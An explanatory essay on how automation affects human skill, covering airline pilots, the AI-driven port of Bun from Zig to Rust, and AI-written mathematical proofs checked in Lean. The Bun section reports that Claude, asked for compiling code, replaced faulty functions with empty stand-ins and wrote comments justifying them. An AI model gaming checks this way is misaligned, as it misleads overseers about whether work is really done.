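An airliner has several automatic systems that pilots can use separately. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director works out where the nose should point and displays this as bars on a screen, which a pilot flying by hand can follow. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. Other software monitors the equipment and alerts the crew to failures.

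When the autopilot disconnects, one of the pilots has to take the controls, keep the wings level, and hold a suitable nose angle and engine power. If the flight director is also off, the pilot has to work from the basic instruments alone, which pilots call flying on raw data. Meanwhile, the crew has to work out what has failed, which instruments are still reliable and which procedure applies, and a pilot who handles the controls well may still get the diagnosis wrong.

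### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's official accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later.

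The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. It then stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this crew never realised they were in one, although a stall warning had sounded.

Poor handling was part of the problem, since the copilot moved the controls much too strongly for that altitude. But flying the aircraft did not take much skill at first. According to BEA, it would practically have stayed level by itself, and the pilot needed only moderate inputs, mainly to stop it rolling. Steadier handling would have helped, and so would knowing that it was best not to raise or lower the nose.

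BEA suggests several reasons he kept the nose up. He may have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast, or believed that this type of aircraft could not stall. The flight director's bars also showed a nose-up command, and he may have remembered a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees from a procedure meant for take-off. BEA inferred these reasons from the flight recorders, and nobody can confirm what he was thinking.

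The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. He did not recognise the stall either. He had missed the events that led to it and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, needed time to catch up.

The evidence from the accident fits never-skilling at least as well as deskilling, because the copilots' training had never taught them the skill they needed. They had practised responding to stall warnings only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and with the warning expected. Pilots did not normally fly by hand at cruising altitude.

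### Hand control and thinking

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested hand control and thinking separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a NASA simulator. An assistant in the other seat carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real copilot, did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

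The pilots flew fairly well by hand. During arrivals on raw data, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions and more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

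The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer. Nearly all could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but many lost track of what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

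The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of the fault. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 5 did not check the other altimeters. Twelve pilots strayed from their altitude, including all 5 who had not checked.

In another test, the researchers blocked the airspeed system, much as ice had probably done on Air France 447. All but one of the pilots followed the false speed reading until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only 5 added power. Half resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13. The pilots handled it better than the Air France crew, although pilots in a simulator know a test may be coming.

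Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots who use automation for a long time keep their hand control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. The difference may partly reflect how much they had practised each. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but none ever practised navigating without the computer. Missing a point on a chart and straying 10 knots off speed are also not equally hard to avoid. Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so it is unknown how much of their earlier skill they kept.

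A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, avoids some of these problems. The researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, provided they had learned these skills thoroughly. But they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

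Arthur and colleagues (1998) found a similar pattern in research on skills that people had stopped using. In Gan and Gan's summary, people lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. This research helps predict which skills may fade first, but it is a poor guide to how quickly airline pilots will lose them, because pilots use some of their skills on every flight and can maintain others by checking what the automation is doing.

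Casner and colleagues asked the pilots in their study about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed reading failed (0.76). The researchers suspect that pilots who stop following the automation gradually lose these skills. But some pilots may concentrate less than others, which would make them do worse in the test even if they had lost no skill.

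### Recent practice and total experience

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested whether the pilots with the most hours fly best by hand, as they should if flying skill lasts. In a simulator, 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline each flew an approach by hand using raw instrument data, and the researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the ideal path to the runway. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) adds that the pilots were approaching Munich in gusty wind and rain, with cloud down to 270 feet.

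| Pilots | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The short-haul pilots flew more accurately. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than any other factor the researchers considered, including total hours and time since flight school. The long-haul captains had more than four times as many hours as the short-haul first officers, so experience evidently did not make up for infrequent landings.

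Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft may account for some of the difference, since the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots a larger A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Both fleets also used a great deal of automation, so the study is better evidence about the effect of flying fewer landings than about the effect of automation itself.

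These results are consistent with the finding that pilots retain hand-control skills well. Casner's team counted only fairly large errors, whereas the Munich approach measured small deviations. A pilot could lose precision, as the research on accuracy would predict, and still stay within 10 knots and 300 feet.

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson studied 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fares airline. The pilots had to fly an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no automation, then abandon the landing because they could not see the runway. They had flown an average of three manual approaches in the previous month. Ebbatson and his colleagues published a comparison of the pilots' performance with their recent experience in 2010.

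Among the 46 pilots with usable data for this comparison, total flying hours were unrelated to performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month kept a steadier airspeed (the number of approaches had a correlation of −0.44 with the variation in speed). Pilots with more manual flying over their careers moved the controls somewhat differently but did not follow the intended speed or path more accurately.

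The thesis concludes that recent practice has the stronger influence, but its statistics support this less clearly than they seem to. It lists 12 significant links with recent manual approaches and 6 with long-term manual experience. The p-values show that the tests for recent practice were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. Two-sided tests for both would leave 5 significant links with recent practice and 6 with long-term experience. With more than 70 measures, chance alone would produce about 4 significant links for each.

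Pilots also partly choose how often they fly by hand. Those who are good at it may do it more, so practice could be a result of skill as well as a cause. This is less of a problem for the Munich study, because the number of landings depended largely on the fleet. Together, the studies make it likely that precise hand flying needs regular practice, but none shows how much is enough.

### From advice to minimum practice

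According to Gan and Gan, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in training and in ordinary flights, citing an increase in manual handling errors. It reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a working group from government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

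Three years later the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA, which had recommended more manual flying practice, was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The agency also had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at flying without it.

Under 14 CFR 121.439, a US federal regulation in force in 2026, an airline pilot may not serve on a type of aircraft without having made at least three takeoffs and three landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

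The rules for nuclear reactor operators are more demanding. Under 10 CFR 55.53, a licensed operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before resuming. 10 CFR 55.59 also requires an annual operating test for every licence holder and annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

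### What the rules secure

Employers can use ordinary records to check whether people have met a minimum amount of practice, and so identify those who have done almost none. Whether the minimum preserves a particular skill depends on how high it is and what people do during practice.

The American minimum for pilots, three landings in 90 days, is low. The long-haul pilots in the Munich study averaged 2.4 to 3.5 landings a month, or roughly 7 to 10 in 90 days. That is more than twice the minimum, yet they flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. The American rule would not have required most of them to land more often.

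The rule also counts takeoffs and landings rather than time spent flying by hand, so pilots can meet it while using the autopilot for most of each flight. More manual flying might not be enough either if pilots leave the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think flying this way probably doesn't maintain instrument-scanning skills, because the pilot only has to follow the flight director's bars. It also gives no practice in navigating without the computer. A useful record would therefore list which systems were off, as well as how often the pilot took the controls.

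The Air France copilots needed practice at diagnosing an unfamiliar failure at high altitude. No amount of landing practice would have taught them to recognise a stall at 35,000 feet, because landing is a different task.

Reactor operators must work at least 56 hours a quarter, which keeps them familiar with the plant and its current condition. But on most shifts nothing goes badly wrong, so even an operator who works every day may get little practice in emergencies. This is presumably why the nuclear rules also require operators to practise abnormal events and take an operating test. The practice covers some of what normal shifts leave out, and the test lets an examiner check whether the practice has worked.

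Tests have limits too. Ebbatson's pilots had all passed their annual licence check immediately before his exercise, yet an examiner rated the manual flying of 22 percent of them as tolerable but notably weak. A second examiner independently scored some of the flights and nearly always agreed. The exercise was deliberately hard, and none of these pilots was necessarily dangerous. But a pass evidently showed only that a pilot had met the minimum standard, not how well the pilot would cope with a more difficult approach.

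In another test of basic flying, 30 airline pilots flew five instrument manoeuvres without automation (Gillen, 2010, *Diminishing Skills?*). Their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate, although all of them were presumably qualified to carry passengers at the time.

Regulators would learn more by testing the rare task itself, without telling people which failure to expect. In the 747 experiment, for example, the usual alert was disabled, and the pilots had to notice for themselves that an instrument was wrong. Such a test could also catch pilots who handle the aircraft well but trust a faulty reading. The failure would have to change often, because pilots who know that the altimeter will fail no longer need to work out what is wrong.

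### Simulators and live practice

Simulators let pilots practise events that would be unacceptable with passengers on board, such as a stall or the loss of an engine. An instructor can repeat an emergency until the crew handles it properly. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. This does not mean that simulation can reproduce the full range of cases people meet at work.

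The main weakness of simulator training is that it is predictable. The BEA found that pilots were more or less familiar with the failures they would face, so the sessions did not prepare them for the shock of a real one. A simulator could also show a loss of airspeed information as a simple disagreement between instruments, while a real failure might set off many warnings at once.

In the 747 experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline at least sometimes had them practise dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the rest. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those failures without making them better at diagnosing a new one.

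Live practice includes real weather, traffic and distractions, and it uses no simulator time. But the pilots Ebbatson interviewed said that switching off the automation adds to their workload and may lead them to stray outside the permitted limits, while their skills may fade if they leave it on.

The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England chose to fly the approach by hand because the weather was fairly good. They forgot to select one of the flight director's modes, passed through the correct descent path and had to continue on raw data. The pilot could not stabilise the aircraft, which landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor. More practice might have prevented the accident, but the crew had created the situation by flying manually when they did not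 have to.

Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul crews also fly some short-haul routes, or move between the two more often. This would give them more landings without asking them to switch off extra systems on a long flight. It would do little to help them diagnose rare failures, so they would still need a simulator for that. Combining manual flying in good conditions with unfamiliar failures in a simulator seems better than either alone.

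### Weighing safety against lost skill

Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which cockpits became more automated, but engines, weather forecasting and training also improved, so automation cannot account for the whole gain. The harm from lost skill is equally hard to measure, because accident reports rarely establish what a crew could have done with more practice.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that automation prevents one accident per million flights, and that pilots unexpectedly have to take over on one flight in 10,000, or 100 times per million flights. Lost skill would cancel the benefit only if it raised the chance of an accident at each takeover by one percentage point. If it raised the chance by 0.2 percentage points, it would cause 0.2 accidents per million flights, and automation would still prevent 0.8 overall.

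In that example, an airline that gave up automation to preserve its pilots' skill would make flying more dangerous. But it could keep the automation and make its pilots practise. If practice halved the harm from lost skill, it would prevent another 0.1 accidents per million flights. The airline could lose that small benefit if manual flying with passengers on board caused as many accidents as it prevented. Simulator practice avoids that risk, so its main drawback is the time it takes pilots and instructors.

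## Software written by AI and the people who must maintain it

A program can stay in use for decades, and someone has to keep repairing and adapting it. If an AI wrote most of the code, the people responsible for it may never have learned how it works. The port of Bun in May 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of one engineer supervising an AI that wrote a very large program.

### How Claude ported Bun

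Bun is a free toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, using the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes using AI to translate it into another language, Rust, while keeping its behaviour the same. He used Claude Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic, which makes the model, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner. Most of what is known about the translation comes from him.

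He wanted to switch because of memory bugs. A program must release each piece of memory exactly once, after it finishes using it. Zig programmers write most of this cleanup themselves, and Bun's developers kept making mistakes in it. Rust does much of it automatically, and its compiler, which turns the code into a working program, catches many of the remaining errors.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand, and says the team would never have done it. With Claude, the port took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

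Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. A second document listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He read both, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

About 50 automated workflows divided the work among as many as 64 copies of Claude at a time. Typically, one copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the reasons for it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them found that new code the compiler had accepted would release some memory too early and then release it again.

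Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and changing their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any that needed a paragraph of justification, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours.

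### What the tests covered and what Sumner read

Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port, making it the main version of the code, once every test passed on all six platforms. He says nobody had deleted or skipped any tests, and he checked that they were really running.

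This is strong evidence that the new Bun behaved like the old one in the situations the tests covered, but much weaker evidence about other situations. The port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before. In one case, Claude used a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Another fault appeared only in the release version, because Rust leaves certain checks out of release versions and one of those checks contained a step the program needed.

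Sumner read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original, but doesn't claim to have read all of it. The port added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 35 days, about three times as long as the whole port took. For the rest, he relied on the tests and on checking that the copies of Claude reviewing the code were catching discrepancies.

### Defects and fixes since the port

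By July, all 19 known regressions had fixes. Bun's developers released the first Rust version on 20 August. The Bun (2026) release notes for version 1.4 list over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, so the figure is not a count of porting mistakes. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that were gone from the Rust one. Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with another 202 fixes, many of which may be unrelated to the port.

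Both people and AI make these fixes. An automated system continually feeds unusual input to parts of Bun and sends any bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a human to review. This had produced around 15 proposed fixes by July. *Crash fixes and Bun internals hardening* (2026), a summary of 20 changes from around the start of June, credits one fix to a developer called alii and another to robobun, apparently an automated account. No one seems to have published a test of how well the team can repair the Rust code without AI.

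Outside evidence suggests that the port works well. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Prisma, which hosts applications, adopted the port after finding that the old version could stop answering database queries when a paused machine resumed.

### Naur's argument

The developers already knew the program, so they can probably maintain a million lines of code that none of them has fully read. Sumner had Claude translate the Zig code into Rust as literally as possible, partly so that they could still maintain the result. He says anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one.

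Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory, meaning an understanding of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. On this view, the code and its documentation contain only part of what the programmers know, and nobody can fully recover the rest by reading them. *Peter Naur*, a page of reading notes, quotes his warning that a program decays when people modify it without properly understanding it.

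Suppose an online shop's program waits ten minutes before sending each order to the warehouse. The code shows the delay, but only the programmer who added it remembers that many customers cancel within a few minutes. If she leaves, and her successor removes the delay to speed up deliveries, the warehouse will start packing cancelled orders.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust kept most of the program's structure, and the people who understood that structure stayed with the project. The port is therefore weak evidence about programs that an AI designed from the start, which may never have had a human who understood them. Bun's developers also plan to make the code look more like ordinary Rust, so they will need to keep learning it as their knowledge of the Zig version gradually becomes less useful.

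### Tests, documentation and AI explanations

Tests can preserve what a program does, but they rarely record the reason for it. If the shop's delay had a test, the new programmer would know that someone had wanted the delay, but not whether the shop still needs it.

Tests can also preserve a bad decision. Before version 1.4.1, Bun could check a website's security certificate against a name in the request's header instead of the name in the web address. The developers decided this was insecure and changed it. A test of the old behaviour would have passed until then, because the program was doing what its programmers intended.

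Documentation can record reasons, but somebody has to read it and act on it. Claude had left a comment beside the placeholder of 64 saying it was temporary, but the placeholder still caused trouble for users. The Finnish accountants also lost their understanding, even though they had a manual.

A programmer can ask an AI to explain the exact part of the code that puzzles her. The copy of Claude that found the memory fault had only the changed code, so a model can evidently work out a lot from text. But if nobody recorded why the code was written a certain way, the model can't recover the reason. It may offer a plausible guess, which a programmer who doesn't know the program will find hard to tell from the real reason.

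Explanations are probably most useful for helping people build their own understanding, as they seemed to do for the two developers in the Trio experiment who questioned the AI about its code. Programmers keep some of what they learn from an explanation if they lose access to the model, but they may keep very little if they only used the explanation to approve a change.

### More code and less human review

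Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its own model, Claude, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that 17 percent of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) showed traces of AI by the end of the study. The true share was probably higher, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

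Colleagues usually review a pull request before anyone merges it. Review catches mistakes and teaches the reviewers about code they didn't write, which helps a team keep its understanding of a program up to date.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company after its chief technology officer, in June 2025, gave engineers twelve months to double the number of merged pull requests per person with the help of AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

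| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but some of that growth may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' main estimate of the increase associated with AI is 1.46 times. They did not randomly assign developers to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

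Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss some defects and are poor indicators of how easy the code will be to maintain. A badly organised program can run well for years before anyone needs to change it.

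The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, so the number without any human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment rose about 1.7-fold. People were discussing more code than before but a smaller share of what the company produced, so the part of the program that no human had looked at closely was probably growing.

Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, which suggests that reviewers did not single out AI-written code for less attention. In the open-source AI projects, the review rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for it. Among those that *Comprehension Audits* calls "fleet operators", presumably people who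 run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than even core members. Their changes may have been smaller or simpler, but these contributors probably also knew the program least, so some of their code may have been added without anyone understanding it well.

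### Experiments on maintaining AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other people to work on later. Developers modified code by hand that others had written, some of it with AI and some without. The researchers found no clear difference between the two, and at most a small sign of better code quality in one subgroup.

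This is reassuring about the code itself, but the experiment did not address Naur's main concern. The developers who modified the code had not written either version, so the experiment does not show whether the original programmers understood their own code less well after using AI. The researchers also looked at individual files rather than the structure of a large system, and noted that newer assistants were already far more capable than the ones they had studied.

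Other studies suggest that people who use AI to write code understand it less well. One is *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which He and colleagues cite as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes another study, in which people who worked with an autonomous agent reported understanding their work less well than when they used more limited AI. These results can be consistent with those of Borg and colleagues, because AI can write readable code that its user has never read.

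### What developers say they have gained

In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 developers at Microsoft to take a survey asking whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. They analysed answers from 331 of them.

Despite the wording, 45 percent described familiar work they could now do faster. Another 37 percent described work they would not have done before, because they lacked the skill or it would have taken too long to be worthwhile. One said they could take on "org-scale problems that would have been out of reach solo". Most of the remaining answers described new kinds of work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them.

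Some developers said they had learned new skills with AI, which is a real gain if they can still use those skills without it. But the survey did not test their skills, and people can misjudge how AI affects them. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers took 19 percent longer with AI while believing it had sped them up. The question covered only gains, and fewer than one in ten of the invited developers responded, so the survey is a poor guide to how many have lost skills. The researchers warn that some could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. This is a plausible risk, but they did not measure how common it is.

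Many developers had also begun writing down what they knew, because agents need context and standards to work from. This could help with the problem Naur described. If the shop's programmer had written a file explaining the ten-minute delay to an agent, her successor could have read it too.

### What a team needs if the model is withdrawn

A program can usually keep running without the model that wrote it, unless it calls the model while it runs. Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, five days after the US government order that led Anthropic to suspend the model, Fable 5. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner didn't want to say much about the port at a meeting in San Francisco because the model was still suspended. The suspension didn't affect the program itself. But software can't run unchanged forever.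 For example, version 1.4 of Bun removed 25 expired or distrusted certificates from the list it uses to decide which websites to trust.

Changing a program requires someone who knows what it is for, where a change belongs and what else it might break. Bun's developers could probably make modest changes to the Rust code by hand, though more slowly. A team that had never understood its program would have to study it first, and might add a feature in a way that makes the next change harder.

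*Repairing* a program can be more difficult, because the team doesn't choose when it breaks or which part fails. The database fault that Prisma found in the old version of Bun produced no error message. The program was still counting dead connections as live, so new queries waited for a place that would never become free. Finding such a fault requires a good understanding of how the parts should work together. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ability to debug and check AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, so a team with only junior staff and an AI could have serious difficulty making repairs without the AI. Going back to the previous version may get users working again in the meantime, if it didn't have the same fault.

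*Rebuilding* a program means writing it again from its code, its tests and whatever people remember. Bun's developers already depended on AI for this, since they would never have done the port by hand. They had not been deskilled, because they could never have written a million lines in 11 days themselves. If they lost all AI tools, they could still read the old Zig code, but it lacks everything they have added since. They would also have their tests, which would help any team check a new version but wouldn't show how to design it.

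For all of these tasks except running the program, a second model could do much of what the first one did, but a team that lost access to every capable model would have to rely on its members' own understanding.

### Code whose human authors have left

Long before AI could write code, programmers had to maintain code written by people they could no longer ask about it. They read it, made small changes to see what happened, and gradually came to understand it. A team that inherits AI-written code can do the same, and the results of Borg and colleagues suggest that the code needn't be any harder to read.

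Losing a model may in one respect matter less than losing a colleague. An experienced programmer may remember a decision she made five years ago, but a copy of Claude starting a new task usually has only the information in its instructions and files, so another model of similar ability can start from almost the same place. It would therefore be sensible for teams to keep the instructions they gave the model along with the code.

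But human authors usually leave one at a time, often after working with their replacements, whereas a withdrawn model disappears from every team on the same day. Human-written code also grew slowly enough for people to follow, and its author had normally understood it at least once. A team using AI can accumulate more code in a few months than its members could read in that time.

AI also seems to help less with old code, where people most need a substitute for the programmers who wrote it and have since left. When developers at the company that He and colleagues studied adopted AI, their output rose by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent increase could be due to chance. The older code included a core that dated from 2012. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the difference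 is what one would expect if much of the knowledge needed to change old code had never been written down.

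## Mathematical proofs written by AI

A mathematical proof should contain everything a reader needs to be sure of its conclusion, so losing its author should matter less than it does for a computer program. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of proofs written by an AI model that nobody outside the company could use. Mathematicians can check these proofs, but it is less clear whether they can learn enough from them to prove the next theorem on their own.

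### What OpenAI released

The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each with a main result and, in some cases, consequences of it or alternative proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, about 9 percent of the problems led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing.

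One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis implies that none of these zeros has a real part above 1/2, and the weaker version replaces 1/2 with 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction".

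OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Sources differ on how many there are. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says they cover about 42 percent of the main results, which would be roughly 156 if each family has one main result. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 results, while The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*, counted 127 papers. The 300 may come from applying the 42 percent to all the manuscripts. Some counts may also be older, since OpenAI promised to keep adding Lean proofs.

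By any of these counts, more than half of the results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that those without one could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers.

### How a computer checks a proof

Formal verification begins with a statement in a formal language, which has exact rules for what every symbol means. A person or an AI then supplies a proof object, a piece of code that records how the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A small program called the kernel checks each inference in the proof object against a fixed set of logical rules. The check does not depend on who found the proof or how.

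A very short example in Lean shows that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which is that for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" gives a proof of "q and p". The part after `:=` is the proof. It puts the second half of h, which proves q, before the first half, which proves p. The kernel checks that each piece proves what its position requires. It would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because `h.1` proves p where the statement needs a proof of q.

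A research proof needs many more of these steps, but the kernel checks them in the same way. Because the kernel is small, experts can inspect it closely or write a second one and compare the results. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten earlier results with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry".

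### What people still have to judge

A Lean proof is only as good as the formal statement it proves, as the research group Epoch AI points out about the 68 open problems it uses to test AI. Epoch took 50 of the formal statements from a Google project and had AI write the other 18. These are fairly simple, but Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and warn that errors may remain.

Theorems are easy to misstate in a proof assistant such as Lean. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so an author who writes "natural numbers" and forgets to exclude zero has made a different claim, which is false because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could then give a valid proof that this claim is false, but the proof would not refute Fermat's theorem.

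The definitions behind a statement can mislead in the same way. Lean's standard library sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, which is convenient for programmers but surprises people who expect it to have no value. A definition may also describe something that does not exist. For example, the statement that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square is true only because there are no such primes.

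Lean's proof-checking kernel accepts a trivial theorem as readily as a deep one, so people also have to judge whether a result matters and whether it is new. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Both had passed Lean's checks, which don't cover whether earlier work is credited.

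Even so, Lean saves a great deal of work, because a specialist can read a statement and its definitions instead of a proof that may be more than 100 pages long. The reader does have to be a specialist, because someone who does not know the subject will have trouble seeing that a definition is slightly wrong.

### What mathematicians have found

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding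 the error behind the withdrawals.

The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the release, but that figure is not an error rate, because mathematicians could have read only a small part of the release in a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

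Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his specialty. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have started by announcing the results that had Lean proofs. That would have spared specialists from searching for sign errors while they were still working out which papers mattered.

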